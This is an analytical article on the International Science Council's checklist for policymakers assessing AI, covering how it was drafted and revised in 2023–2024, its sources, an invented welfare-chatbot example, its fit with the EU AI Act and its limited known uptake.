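# The International Science Council's guide for policymakers on AI: how it was made, revised and received

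## Why the ISC wrote a checklist instead of assessing AI itself

The International Science Council (ISC) is a non-governmental organisation in Paris whose roughly 250 members are science academies, scientific unions, research councils and similar bodies. In October 2023, a week before the British government's AI Safety Summit, it published a discussion paper, *A framework for evaluating rapidly developing digital and related technologies* (2023), with a draft checklist for judging the effects of artificial intelligence and other fast-moving technologies. It published a revised version, *A guide for policy-makers* (2024), in April 2024. Both versions consist mainly of a long table. Each row names an issue, such as privacy, mental health or energy use, and gives one or more questions about a technology, which the ISC leaves for governments, regulators or companies to answer.

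Two New Zealanders drafted both versions. Peter Gluckman was then president of the ISC and director of Koi Tū, a think tank at the University of Auckland, and had earlier been chief science adviser to New Zealand's prime ministers. Hema Sridhar spent nearly twenty years in government, mostly in defence and national security, and was chief science adviser at the Ministry of Defence before she joined Koi Tū, according to its profile *Hema Sridhar*. Koi Tū named both as lead authors in its press release for the draft, *Call for framework to evaluate new AI tech*. In his *Speech at the launch of international technology framework*, in Paris in April 2024, Gluckman said the ISC had worked largely through Sridhar, who led the writing team. The checklist's questions about the individual, social life and civic life grew out of a report Gluckman co-wrote in 2018.

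### From a scientific panel to a list of questions

In March 2023 three scientists proposed an international study of rapid technological change, a more ambitious project than a checklist. In *G20 must set up an international panel on technological change*, Martin Rees, Shivaji Sondhi and K. VijayRaghavan (2023) asked India, then host of the G20 group of large economies, to start the study during its year as host. Rees is an astronomer and former president of the Royal Society, Sondhi is a physicist at Oxford, and VijayRaghavan had been principal scientific adviser to the Indian government.

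The three returned to the subject in February 2026 with *Dealing with the tsunami of AI and other new tech* (2026) in the Hindustan Times. In a passage that the trade site TelecomLive reposted, they wrote that the major economic and scientific powers had needed a shared understanding of what was happening before anyone could act effectively. They thought their earlier suggestion that a long "human equilibrium" was ending now looked less speculative. But their remedy had changed, and the article called on governments to appoint senior science and technology advisers with a mandate to analyse and forecast transformative technologies.

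In Gluckman's account of the checklist, leading scientists, whom he did not name, first asked him whether the ISC would act as an independent assessor of fast-moving AI technologies. He found the idea "superficially appealing". After discussions in New York, Geneva, Paris and Brussels, and with policymakers and academics, the ISC decided that the idea was impractical and that everyone was overlooking a gap between general principles and actual decisions.

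The dates do not quite match. Gluckman said the approach came eighteen months before his speech, which would be about October 2022, before both the release of ChatGPT and the G20 article. He may have been speaking loosely, or the request may have come first. The ISC cited the G20 article in the 2024 guide and thanked all three of its authors, but it is not clear that they were the scientists who approached him. According to the 2023 draft, academics and policy experts had proposed that the ISC produce the checklist, which is a slightly different account. Both could be true, since the draft also mentions that the ISC had considered a non-governmental assessment process before settling on a checklist.

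Neither the speech nor the two papers include a fuller explanation of why it was impractical, so any account is partly guesswork. The best outside evidence is in *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (2024), in which Pouget, Dennis and colleagues looked at who might host a yearly scientific report on the risks of advanced AI. They considered the ISC one of three plausible hosts, and rated its independence and global inclusiveness as strong, its robustness to political and commercial disputes as mixed, and its competence for the job as uncertain. The ISC had only recently expanded its work on AI and would probably need new outside money. It might also have less leverage than a government with AI companies, which hold much of the best data on the most advanced systems.

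The ISC's small size may also help explain the choice, since a standing assessment of AI would have been a large addition to its work. Its *Activity and Achievement Report* (2025) lists 24 staff at its Paris headquarters at the end of 2024 and a budget of about €1.2 million that year for all its activities. It had also run its general reserves down to about €275,000, largely by design.

Still, "impractical" seems to have meant impractical only for the ISC. At the November 2023 summit the British government commissioned an international report on the safety of advanced AI, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. His team, which had the government backing that the ISC lacked, presented an interim version six months later. Others wanted a permanent body. *We need an AI equivalent of the IPCC*, an article on Mustafa Suleyman's website, proposed a panel modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel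 on Climate Change. AEI's *Towards Consensus on AI Science and Governance* (2025) recounts that the UN General Assembly founded a scientific panel on AI in August 2025. Gluckman does not seem to have objected to such work in principle. In September 2024 he signed the Manhattan Declaration, which called for a shared global understanding of AI's capabilities and risks (Koi Tū, *AI experts put forward the Manhattan Declaration*).

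### The argument for a checklist

Gluckman made the case for a checklist most bluntly in his speech. He argued that principles for AI are too general to act on, and that AI is changing too fast to be regulated in general terms yet. He concluded that decision-makers first need a shared list of what to consider. This assumes that such a list would help them.

UNESCO, the OECD (an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries) and the European Commission had all issued principles for AI by the time of the 2023 draft. Gluckman and Sridhar wrote of an "ontological gap" between these principles and any working system of governance. For example, a health regulator who accepts that AI should be fair and transparent still has to decide what to check in a particular hospital's triage software. Researchers at the University of Bath similarly argued in a submission to the UN that principles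 alone cannot resolve the dilemmas policymakers face when they try to write rules.

But some of the principles came with tools. An article from RIS, a research institute in New Delhi, describes UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics, which 193 states adopted, as the most detailed international action plan available. The recommendation includes an Ethical Impact Assessment for identifying a system's effects in advance and afterwards. The OECD also had a tool, and the ISC borrowed heavily from it. *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, published by Tech Policy Press, later made a related complaint about the UN panel, asking why it had not built on instruments already in operation. The ISC says the earlier products had narrower aims. That seems fair, but it leaves a smaller gap for the checklist to fill. In 2023 there was no single list running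 from self-worth to geopolitics, and neither version of the checklist gives an example of a decision that went wrong for lack of one.

The second premise is about timing. Gluckman said in his speech that talk of generic regulation was almost meaningless for a technology moving this fast, and asked, "What would you regulate and why?" Developers release digital products soon after building them, and some properties appear only after release. Salvatore Aricò, the ISC's chief executive, presented the draft by Gluckman and Sridhar as a necessary step between public acceptance of a technology and its possible regulation.

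The same facts can support the opposite conclusion. If a product spreads within months and its faults appear late, waiting can let more people be harmed. In the month of the draft's release, Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argued that safety standards were urgent because companies were in a "race to the bottom", as BusinessLIVE's *The world awakes to dangers of AI* (2023) reported. Some rules can also be written without knowing exactly what a technology will do. The same article describes an executive order by President Biden that obliged AI companies to share their safety test results, and such a duty can outlast several generations of models.

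The ISC's own position is also less clear-cut than the speech. Its papers recommend a "relatively precautionary approach" and accept that some harms could be existential. They suggest using the checklist, among other uses, to support the impact assessments required under the EU AI Act, which is a general regulation. The premise is a better argument against detailed technical rules than for delaying all regulation.

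Gluckman compared the list to a pilot's checklist: even a pilot who thinks there is nothing to ask still has to check. The ISC asks users to examine every item and to treat none as a priority, because a quick look at an irrelevant issue takes little effort and overlooking a relevant one may have serious consequences. Sridhar added, in the Koi Tū release, that people can return to a written assessment in a year or two to see which risks have materialised. The draft stated that better decisions "are more likely" if users consider every domain, which the ISC softened slightly to "seem more likely" in the guide.

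The comparison with pilots makes the checklist look better than it is. A pilot checks things with a known correct state, and skipping one has known consequences. The ISC's questions include whether a language model could change the course of human evolution, which can't be checked that way. A minister with a week to decide also needs to know which five questions matter most. The ISC declined to rank them, which avoids imposing its own priorities, but somebody still has to set some, and users may do so without explaining how. The Tech Policy Press contributors objected to unexplained priorities in the UN panel's report for much the same reason.

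A deeper difficulty is that giving governments the same list of questions does not ensure that they will agree on the answers. Rees and his co-authors wanted the major powers to agree on what was happening. But two governments could work through the ISC's table conscientiously and reach opposite views of the same system, because they would lack the facts that an assessor was supposed to gather. The ISC acknowledged part of this when it offered the checklist as a basis for any formal assessment that others might set up, which suggests that the checklist can complement an assessment but not replace one.

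### The two earlier frameworks

The older source for the ISC's checklist is Gluckman and Allen (2018), *Understanding wellbeing in the context of rapid digital and associated transformations*, a report for the International Network for Governmental Science Advice (INGSA), an ISC affiliate that Gluckman then chaired. The OECD had asked for the report as part of its Going Digital programme. The OECD already published comparative statistics on wellbeing, but Gluckman and Kristiann Allen thought these would miss much of how digital technology affects people. Home ownership figures, for instance, are a poor guide to whether neighbours still know each other.

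They began with long-standing human institutions and asked what was changing in them. They used "institution" in the political economist Elinor Ostrom's broad sense, which covers informal norms as well as laws, and sorted institutions into those of the self, of social life and of civic life. They then drew up a table that set each against four types of technology (monitoring, automation, AI and communication). After circulating a concept paper, they took the table to an expert workshop in London in April 2018. The exercise yielded five areas that standard measures neglected: human development (including early learning), mental health, social inclusion, security and governance.

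The table began as an aid to research and measurement. Gluckman and Allen wanted to know what governments should study and monitor, whereas the ISC wanted people to use the questions when deciding whether and how to govern a particular product. A prompt that helps people think of possibilities in a workshop may be less useful to an official who has to make a decision.

The second source is the OECD's 2022 framework for classifying AI systems. The OECD designed it to help policymakers describe systems consistently, by their context, data, model and task, and connect those features to the OECD's AI principles. The framework is mainly descriptive. Knowing that a model learns from data, or that a company owns it, helps an evaluator identify the kind of system but does not show whether it is harmful. The ISC combined the framework with the wellbeing questions and added its own items on matters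 such as geopolitics.

### Who advised the ISC, and how independent it was

The ISC thanked sixteen people by name in the 2023 draft and added a seventeenth, the statistician David Spiegelhalter, in the 2024 guide. They include the UN technology envoy Amandeep Gill, Bengio, and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who works on AI risk at Cambridge, as well as the three people who wrote the G20 article. Others came from the Royal Society, the Geneva Graduate Institute and the Singapore prime minister's office. A few had ties to the ISC: Rémi Quirion, who was president of INGSA, and two people from the ISC's own data committee. No one is listed with a company affiliation. The ISC also invited comments from scientific researchers and practitioners until 31 December 2023.

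The list is distinguished, but being thanked does not mean that someone endorsed the checklist. The ISC wrote in the draft that those consulted had "generally endorsed" the approach, but this was its own summary and named no one, and the sentence does not appear in the guide's acknowledgements. Some of the people thanked were also involved in the kind of work the ISC had declined to do. Bengio was leading the British-backed assessment, and Ó hÉigeartaigh co-authored the paper that, four months after the guide came out, still listed the ISC as a possible host for an assessment. Their involvement does not imply that they disliked the checklist, only that they probably did not think it was enough.

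The ISC also claimed independence more firmly in 2024 than in 2023. The 2023 version said that any such framework "should ideally" be independent of governments and industry, and the 2024 version said that the ISC's was. The claim of independence from industry looks sound. The ISC's activity report names no AI company among its funders for 2022 to 2024, and in 2024 the ISC adopted a due diligence policy for private and philanthropic money.

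The ISC does receive support from governments. The French state lends the ISC its building for free and pays it €100,000 a year. In 2023 the ISC took in €2.9 million in membership dues, some of it from research councils that governments fund, and €2.8 million from external sources. It has grants from the US National Science Foundation, Canada's International Development Research Centre and New Zealand's business ministry, which pays for work on scientific freedom. The New Zealand ambassador hosted the guide's launch during a visit by the country's science minister, and both authors had spent years advising the New Zealand government.

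None of this is evidence that a government shaped the text. The ISC lists no grant for the checklist, and it has members in so many countries that any one of them would find it hard to use the ISC for its own ends. Pouget and colleagues judged the ISC the most independent of the hosts they compared, but warned that money tied to individual projects could leave it sensitive to its funders. "Independent of government" is a fair description in the sense that no government is known to have commissioned or approved the checklist, but the ISC could not do without government money.

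## What the checklist asks and how it was revised

The table in the 2024 guide groups its rows, or criteria, into broad areas called dimensions, such as civic life or the environment. It has a little over 100 questions. The ISC calls them examples and expects users to add others that suit their circumstances. The list below paraphrases a few questions from each dimension.

| Dimension | Examples of the questions |
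|---|---|
| Individual | Can users opt out, or challenge the output? Could the system make them rely on it too much? |
| Society and social life | Does it affect meaningful human contact? Could it help or harm population health? |
| Economic context | Would a failure disrupt essential services? How mature is the technology? |
| Civic life | Who is accountable when an algorithm causes harm? Will trust in the news media change? |
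| Geopolitical context | Could the technology have military as well as civilian uses? Do technology companies now hold powers that once belonged to states? |
| Environment | Does the system use more energy and resources than it saves? Where does the energy come from? |
| Data and input | Are the data representative and complete enough? Are personal data anonymised? |
| Model | Is the model open-source or proprietary? Can users get information about its limits? |
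| Task and output | What does the system do? How much do humans oversee it? |

The table has no scores, weights or thresholds, so users must decide for themselves whether their written answers justify approval, refusal or something in between. The ISC also issued the table as an editable Excel sheet, so an organisation could add columns for its answers, its evidence or its own weights. The International Science Council (2025) was still offering the same spreadsheet a year later, in slides it prepared for a UN forum.

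The questions are of very different kinds. A supplier can easily say whether a system contains one model or several, though neither answer is good or bad in itself, while nobody can say with much confidence whether nation-states are ceasing to be the main actors in world politics. The ISC also wants users to separate general issues, which arise when a company develops a platform, from those that arise in a particular application. This is sensible, because a ministry that buys a chatbot has little control over how another company trained the underlying model. But the ISC does not mark which criteria belong to which stage, so each user has to sort them.

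### Where the criteria come from

The 2023 draft has 66 criteria and the 2024 guide has 74. These totals come from counting the rows, because the ISC gives none. In the ISC's web version of the guide, a coloured dot beside each criterion shows its origin: yellow for the OECD classification framework, red for the 2018 INGSA report on digital wellbeing, and green for new material. The last three columns of the table below divide up the guide's 74 criteria.

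| Dimension | 2023 draft | 2024 guide | OECD | INGSA | New |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Individual | 14 | 16 | 7 | 7 | 2 |
| Society and social life | 7 | 6 | 0 | 5 | 1 |
| Economic context | 7 | 9 | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| Civic life | 4 | 7 | 0 | 4 | 3 |
| Geopolitical context | 6 | 7 | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| Environment | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Data and input | 9 | 9 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Model | 12 | 12 | 11 | 0 | 1 |
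| Task and output | 6 | 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | **66** | **74** | **38** | **17** | **19** |

About half of the checklist comes from the OECD, and most of that half is technical description. The INGSA report supplied most of the questions on social and civic life. The ISC's own contribution is clearest in the geopolitical and environmental dimensions, where every criterion is new. The ISC says the new material came from consultation, feedback and a review of the literature, but it does not link any criterion to a particular respondent or publication. Ten of the 19 new criteria were already in the draft.

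The environmental dimension still has only two of the 74 criteria, and both are mainly about energy. Water use and discarded hardware would presumably count as "resource consumption", but users would have to think of them themselves.

In a footnote added in 2024, the ISC explains that the checklist's 27 technological criteria, more than a third of the list, are specific to AI and will need revision for other technologies. The ISC nevertheless describes the checklist in the guide as "immediately transferable" to quantum technology and synthetic biology, and Gluckman said in his launch speech that minor amendments would be enough. Someone assessing a gene-edited crop would not need to ask whether a model learns centrally or on local servers, but would need different technical questions, which the ISC has not written. The criteria on social life, politics and trade should carry over much more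 easily.

### What changed between the two versions

The ISC added ten criteria and removed two. It added self-expression and human-machine interaction to the individual dimension, and interoperability and the digital divide to the economic dimension. It added social licence (roughly, whether the public accepts a use), Indigenous knowledge and the scientific system to civic life, and dual use and the fragmentation of the global order to the geopolitical dimension. The tenth new criterion is energy source.

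Some of these fill gaps in the draft, which had no question about military use. That omission is surprising in a checklist for technologies such as synthetic biology, especially given Sridhar's background in defence. Indigenous knowledge is also a distinct issue, and the ISC asks whether a system could corrupt or misappropriate it and whether there is adequate protection. The criterion on the scientific system covers research integrity and trust in science.

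Other additions overlap with material already in the draft. One of the two questions under self-expression, about false or unverifiable claims of expertise, previously appeared under the manipulation of identity and values. Human-machine interaction covers de-skilling and dependency, which is close to the existing question about over-reliance. The checklist therefore grew less in substance than the rise from 66 to 74 suggests.

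The revision removed two criteria as separate rows, equity and trade agreements. In the ISC's draft, the equity question was whether a technology would reduce or increase inequalities, such as economic, social, educational and geographical ones. Its nearest successor, the digital divide, covers only digital inequalities. The human rights criterion does mention fairness, and the public education criterion mentions inequity among students. But the checklist no longer includes a general question about whether a technology makes poor people poorer, which seems to me the most serious loss in the revision.

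The coverage of trade improved. The draft had only a bare question about implications for international trade agreements. In the guide, the new interoperability criterion covers national or global silos that could inhibit free trade, and the fragmentation criterion covers incompatible clusters of regulation. Neither mentions trade agreements, but together they give a trade negotiator a better idea of what to look for.

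The ISC also shortened the criterion on evaluation. In 2023 the question was whether standards or methods existed to evaluate a system's output "or deal with unforeseen emergent properties". The ISC cut the quoted words in 2024. The change is odd because the ISC still warned in the guide that some properties of AI may become apparent only after release. Two other criteria partly cover the point, one on whether a model acquires abilities from use and one on whether anyone can predict jumps in capability, but neither covers how to deal with unforeseen properties once they appear.

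Smaller edits made several questions less neutral. The ISC cut the phrase "and in what direction" from the draft's questions on human rights and wellbeing. The question on public discourse had covered whether it would become more or less polarised, and now covers only whether it will become polarised. Gluckman presented the checklist as covering both positive and negative effects, and some questions still do, such as the one on whether a technology could worsen or relieve mental health problems. The human rights question also became narrower. The draft covered any possible impact, while the guide refers to a system that affects rights "fundamentally", so a modest but widespread effect on privacy might not seem to qualify.

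At least one difference may be a mistake. The ISC's PDF has a criterion called "digital colonization", about the use of data to control other countries' populations. The web version calls it "digital competition", though the question is identical. *Kiwi researchers launch global emerging tech framework* (Wright, 2024), an article in the trade publication iStart shortly after the launch, used "digital colonization". Perhaps someone softened the label on the website, or confused it with the next criterion, geopolitical competition.

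### What happened to the feedback

The ISC collected comments on the draft through a form on its website. In the guide, it reported that many experts and policymakers had supported the checklist, but it did not say how many responses it received or reproduce any of them. It singled out only two points from the comments.

Respondents had noted that some issues belong in several categories. The ISC agreed, giving the example of disinformation, which can harm an individual and also serve a hostile state, but it kept the table's structure. Disinformation appears under the individual dimension, in the questions on manipulation and on reputation, and again under geopolitics, with no cross-references. A team that divided the dimensions among its members could easily assess the same problem three times and reach three different answers.

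The other point was a suggestion to include case studies, which would test the checklist and could lead to guidelines on using it. The ISC declined for three reasons. Case studies would take a lot of work, they might narrow people's ideas of what the checklist was for, and policymakers could do them better with experts who knew the country or context. The last reason is a good one, because a case from Singapore might mislead an official in Kenya. But it supports including several varied cases, or publishing some later, more than having none. Two or three short examples would also have shown how long an assessment takes and what a finished one looks like.

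The decision also makes one of the ISC's later descriptions hard to justify. Both versions say the checklist could help establish a "validated common taxonomy" of issues. But the International Science Council's *Unlocking the Future* (2024), a news item for the launch, says the guide "provides a validated taxonomy", and the ISC's *Annual Report 2024* (2025) repeats the claim. The consultation may have confirmed that experts found the list sensible, but the guide doesn't report any test of it on a real technology, which the respondents had proposed.

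The ISC had planned a more substantial follow-up. It wrote in the 2023 draft that, depending on the response, it would form an expert working group to develop or amend the checklist, with members from different regions and from fields including technology assessment, public policy and sociology. *NZ researchers propose framework to bridge gap between AI principles and governance* (2023), an article from ITP, New Zealand's professional body for IT, also reported that the ISC would look to form a group based on the feedback.

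The ISC probably never formed a working group for the checklist. Its activity report for October 2021 to December 2024 lists seven advisory bodies and working groups and another 17 steering groups and expert bodies, on subjects from plastic pollution to biological weapons. None is for the checklist. The annual report for 2024 describes the guide without mentioning a working group, and the governance chapter of the *Annual Report 2025* (2026) mentions only one, on membership dues. An informal group could be missing from these reports, but the ISC credits the drafting of both versions to Gluckman and Sridhar alone.

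The guide's wording suggests that the ISC had dropped the plan by April 2024. The closing section no longer mentions a working group, and it lists the fields the group's members were to come from as fields to which the checklist is relevant. In the draft, the ISC also concluded that it should "produce and maintain" the checklist, but the guide omits "and maintain". The guide still calls the checklist "adaptive and evolving", though it is unclear who would adapt it without a group to maintain it. The ISC has given no reason for the change. A shortage of money or staff time might explain it, but a lack of interest is unlikely to, since the ISC reported a strongly favourable response. Gluckman's term as president was due to end in October 2026, so any further revision would probably need the support of his successor, the physicist Robbert Dijkgraaf.

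### The uses the ISC proposes

The draft has five proposed uses and the guide has seven. Four appear in both:

- connecting general principles with the assessment of actual technologies
- informing impact assessments, including those under the EU AI Act
- testing and improving ethical principles for AI
- taking stock of existing laws and policies to find gaps

The fifth use suggested in the draft was assessing other technologies, such as synthetic biology. The ISC moved this suggestion into the main text of the guide. It then added three new uses: scanning for future risks, supporting governments' own use of AI, and informing public debate about how governments use AI and data. It also made some of the older suggestions more specific. For example, a government writing a national AI strategy could use the checklist to give different groups a common picture of the risks and opportunities.

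The table seems well suited to a stocktake, in which an official compares existing laws with the criteria and looks for gaps. Using it to support government use of AI is harder. The ISC suggests that agencies could use the checklist to define "appropriate risk thresholds", but the table gives no basis for setting one. An agency could learn from it that privacy should have a threshold, but would have to find the level elsewhere.

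### An invented example: a chatbot for welfare claimants

Gluckman said in Koi Tū's *NZ researchers drive work on international AI framework* that people need to consider such questions in a specific context. In a hypothetical case that does not come from the ISC, a welfare ministry is considering a chatbot that would tell people which benefits they might be entitled to and how to apply. It would not decide claims. A company would supply the chatbot, using a large language model that another company had trained.

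The first criterion in the table is users' competency with AI. It would lead the ministry to consider who will use the service, including people who have just lost a job, are ill or struggle with official language. Many of them may mistake a confident answer for a formal decision. The ISC also asks how users will receive information and cautions. The ministry could satisfy that question as written by putting a line at the top of the screen saying that answers may be wrong, but it would still have to find out whether anyone reads the line or acts differently afterwards.

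Under optionality, the checklist asks whether people can opt out of the system or challenge its output. If the ministry plans to pay for the chatbot by closing the telephone line and the local office, people who opt out will have few other ways to get help. The 2023 draft asked whether users *should* be able to challenge the output, and the 2024 guide asks whether they can. Under either wording, the ministry has to decide how much to spend on keeping human advisers.

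Privacy is complicated because a claimant may describe a disability or a violent partner in a conversation that might pass through the ministry, the supplier and the company that runs the model. The ISC's question about "diffused responsibilities" applies well here. It would lead the ministry to ask for a clear division of duties in the contract, but it does not specify how long anyone may keep the records or whether the supplier may train on them.

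The digital divide criterion would draw attention to people with no smartphone or reliable connection. It would help less if the chatbot worked well for people with simple claims but badly for those with several overlapping benefits, who tend to be poorer. This is not clearly a digital inequality, because everyone has the same access, but the effect is still unequal. The equity criterion in the draft would have covered this directly. A careful user of the guide might still identify the problem by considering fairness, which comes under human rights, or the quality of the data.

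Under that last criterion, the ISC asks whether the data are fit for purpose, representative and complete enough, and how prone they are to error. For a welfare chatbot, this means checking that the material covers unusual households as well as common ones. Another criterion is whether the data are static or updated. Benefit rates and rules change, so the ministry would need someone to update the chatbot on the day they do.

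Suppose the chatbot wrongly tells a man whose working hours have been cut that he can't claim housing support. He doesn't apply, and loses three months of payments before a friend corrects him. The rule of law criterion includes the question of whom to hold accountable for an algorithm's adverse outcomes. This is the right question to ask before launch, and the answer could be the ministry, the supplier or nobody, depending on the contract and the country's law. The ministry would also have to decide whether to honour the chatbot's mistakes, for instance by backdating the man's claim.

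Finally, the evaluation criterion would prompt the ministry to look for standards or methods for judging the chatbot's answers. The ministry might test the chatbot on several hundred past cases and find that 5% of its answers are wrong. It would have to decide whether wrongly discouraging a claim is worse than wrongly encouraging one, and how many errors of each kind to accept. It would also need to know how often its own staff give wrong advice, but none of the 74 criteria prompts it to find out.

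## Who has used the guide

No real ministry, regulator or company is publicly known to have worked through the checklist as the invented welfare ministry did. There is plenty of evidence that the ISC promoted the guide, and some that other organisations mentioned it, but neither shows that anyone used the checklist in a decision, a policy or an assessment.

People may have used the guide even though there is no public record of it. Anyone can download the spreadsheet and fill it in without telling the ISC, and governments rarely publish the working papers behind a decision. An official could also have borrowed a few questions without naming their source. Wide use would probably have left some trace, though, at least in the ISC's own reports.

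### How the ISC promoted it

The International Science Council (ISC) released both versions of the guide shortly before large international meetings. Releasing the draft a week before the AI Safety Summit was good for publicity but left delegates little time to use it. The ISC published the final version on 17 April 2024, six days before science and technology ministers met at the OECD in Paris. It launched the guide at a reception at the New Zealand embassy, where, according to Koi Tū, the special guest was Judith Collins, New Zealand's minister of science, innovation and technology.

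In its launch announcement, the International Science Council said it would share the guide at a working lunch for ministers on AI in science. Gluckman was also due to speak at the OECD meeting, but about the green transition. The council later wrote in its activity report that Gluckman "and other leaders" had emphasised the guide's value at the meeting. It did not name the other leaders or report that any minister had agreed to try the checklist.

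The International Society for Digital Earth, an ISC member, reposted the announcement, including a misprint that gave the dates of the ministers' meeting as "23-34 April". In New Zealand, ITP had covered the draft, and Wright covered the guide for iStart. The guide therefore reached people outside the ISC, but this coverage doesn't show that anyone used its 74 criteria to assess a technology.

A year later the ISC presented the guide again, at the UN's 2025 forum on science, technology and innovation. Its slides, *Science and AI for the SDGs*, presented the checklist as a way to help decision-makers "understand, navigate, and leverage AI". They contain only a description and links to the guide and the spreadsheet, and don't mention any country that had tried the checklist.

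### New Zealand, the likeliest user

New Zealand seems the most promising place to look for people who have used the guide, because its authors have links to the government there. Officials there were also writing their own guidance on AI soon after the launch.

According to the Government Chief Digital Officer's *Artificial intelligence (AI)*, that guidance includes a framework for AI in the public service, which is now part of the national AI strategy of July 2025. But iStart's *Govt releases Kiwi public sector AI guidance* reported that the framework was based on the OECD's AI principles, which the government had committed to adopting in June 2024, two months after the guide's launch.

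One pillar of the Government Chief Digital Officer's *Public Service Artificial Intelligence Framework* is social licence, meaning that the public and government staff trust the way the public service uses AI. Social licence is also one of the ISC's criteria, and the ISC suggested that governments use the checklist to help establish it. However, the phrase is much older than either document, so its appearance in both is weak evidence of borrowing.

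The ISC borrowed its questions about data, models and human oversight from the OECD, which may also help explain why examples of the guide's use are hard to find. Officials who wanted those questions could go directly to the OECD, whose principles their government had probably already endorsed. They would have had more reason to consult the ISC about social life or geopolitics, but an agency choosing software may not see those as part of its job.

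### What the EU AI Act requires

The ISC's most specific suggestion was that organisations could use the checklist for impact assessments under the EU AI Act. According to the guide, the Act requires such assessments from organisations that provide AI tools or adopt AI in their processes.

This overstates the duty. Article 27 of the final Act requires an assessment of the impact on fundamental rights, but only from some users of systems that the Act classes as high-risk. They are mainly public bodies and private providers of public services, plus organisations that use AI to judge people's creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. A company that buys a tool to summarise its meetings has no such duty. Developers of high-risk systems have a separate obligation to run a risk management process. The ISC may have relied on an earlier text, since it dated the Act to 2023 in a footnote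 and the EU adopted the final version after the guide came out.

The hypothetical welfare chatbot is a borderline case. A system that a public authority uses to evaluate people's eligibility for essential benefits counts as high-risk, but the chatbot only tells people what they might be able to claim.

For the assessments that the Act does require, the checklist is a partial fit. Article 27 lists what an assessment must contain:

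- how the organisation will use the system, for how long and how often
- which groups of people it is likely to affect, and the specific risks of harm to them
- how humans will oversee it
- what the organisation will do if the risks materialise, including its arrangements for complaints

The ISC's table includes questions about affected people, human rights, human oversight and whether users can challenge an output. It has none about how often an organisation will use a system or what the organisation will do if something goes wrong. It also covers topics that a town council would not legally have to consider in its assessment under the EU's AI Act, such as whether nation-states are losing power to technology companies. The Act instructs the EU's AI Office to write a template questionnaire, which most organisations would presumably prefer to a general checklist. The ISC's table might still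 help a team think of harms it had missed, but the team would need to do the rest of the assessment some other way.

There has also been little time to use the checklist in this way. The Act originally set the duty to start in August 2026, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing it to December 2027 at the latest. The lack of known examples under the Act is therefore much less informative than the lack of examples elsewhere.

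### The ISC's reports on its own work

The ISC's activity report for October 2021 to December 2024 has one paragraph on the guide. It covers the launch and the purpose of the checklist, including "supporting the creation of national AI strategies", but names no government that used the guide. The report lists "main outcomes" for many other projects but not for the guide. For example, it credits a research programme for early-career African scientists with contributions to air-quality legislation in Kenya.

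The International Science Council does not mention the guide in its annual report for 2025, even in its account of the UN forum where it had presented the checklist. The report lists no new edition among the year's publications and no work on the checklist among active projects. The April 2024 text appears to be the latest version.

The ISC's work on AI in 2025 was on a different subject: how national research systems were adopting AI, with particular attention to gaps in infrastructure, data access and regulatory capacity in poorer countries. In September it also published three primers, on types of AI, data, and the environmental impact of AI in science. These are meant mainly to help scientific organisations and policymakers bring AI into research, not to help governments decide whether to allow a product.

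The ISC does name users of its other work. It publishes the Hazard Information Profiles, a set of standard descriptions of hazards, with the UN Office for Disaster Risk Reduction. More than 200 experts contributed to the 2025 revision, and over 100 users and reviewers helped test and refine it. The ISC reports that the UN office uses the revised profiles in its system for tracking disaster losses, and that they are part of a statistical framework the UN Statistical Commission approved in March 2026. It also reports that New Zealand's national academy endorsed the ISC's interpretation of the right to participate in and benefit from science.

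The ISC publicises uptake when it has some to report, so its silence about the checklist suggests that it knew of no prominent user. The comparison with the hazard profiles is a little unfair, because a UN agency co-published them and needed standard definitions for its own systems. The ISC published the checklist alone, and no agency had a ready-made use for it, which may partly explain the apparent lack of uptake.

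The change of president could make the guide even less visible. Dijkgraaf, Gluckman's designated successor, is a former Dutch minister of education, culture and science and a former director of the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. The ISC said his appointment signalled continuity in its commitment to scientific excellence, multilateral engagement and stronger science systems. He may well support the guide, but neither Gluckman nor his co-author, Sridhar, who works for Koi Tū, would be leading the ISC.

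### Comparison with the UN advisory body's risks

The UN secretary-general convened a temporary advisory body on AI in October 2023, the same month as the ISC's draft. The body had 39 members from 33 countries, according to the United Nations' *Governing AI for Humanity*. That December, it published an interim report that listed risks in six categories (UN Secretary-General's AI Advisory Body, 2023). The ISC wrote in the guide that these were "broadly aligned" with its own framing, and suggested using the checklist to build consensus on emerging risks and test their severity.

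| UN category | Closest ISC dimension | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals | Individual | The UN body includes physical safety, for example around autonomous cars |
| Groups | None | The ISC scatters discrimination and marginalisation across several dimensions |
| Society | Society and social life, civic life, geopolitical context | The ISC separates domestic issues from international ones |
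| Economy | Economic context | The UN body includes unequal economic opportunity, while the ISC's economic questions cover only digital inequality |
| (Eco)systems | Environment, economic context | The UN body puts finance, infrastructure and nature together |
| Values and norms | Society and social life | The ISC has one criterion on societal values, and the UN body a whole category |

The ISC's claim is fair at the level of broad subjects, since both lists cover human rights, mental health, democracy, disinformation, security and the environment. They differ more in detail, and two differences expose gaps in the ISC's checklist. It has no criterion on whether a system could physically injure someone, which is surprising for a list meant to cover everything from individuals to geopolitics. It also has no equivalent of the UN's "Groups" category, which names children, elderly people and people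 with disabilities. The ISC does ask which stakeholders a system will affect, with children and vulnerable people among its examples, but policymakers may answer by listing people without describing what might happen to them.

Two groups listing the effects of AI in late 2023 would likely choose many of the same headings, so the similarity is not evidence that the UN body used the ISC's draft. The UN body compared nine existing governance initiatives, including the EU AI Act and the OECD principles, but not the ISC's draft.

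The two groups also had different views on how useful a list of risks can be. The UN body called compiling a comprehensive list of AI risks for all time "a fool's errand", and thought it more useful to start by asking who is vulnerable. It planned to develop its own categories into a risk assessment framework.

### The UN's scientific panel

The UN body also proposed an expert-led process, similar to the IPCC, that would independently assess where AI was heading and report perhaps every six months. It saw no authoritative institution for such assessments. The proposed role was close to the assessor role that the ISC had declined.

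Governments took up the idea of a scientific panel in the Global Digital Compact, which they adopted at a UN summit in September 2024. After negotiations between governments, the General Assembly established the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025 (Onmanorama, 2026). The panel has 40 members serving three-year terms (The Standard, *UN report sees enormous potential benefits and big risks from AI*). It first met on 3 March 2026 and issued a preliminary report on 1 July, in time for a meeting of governments in Geneva the following week.

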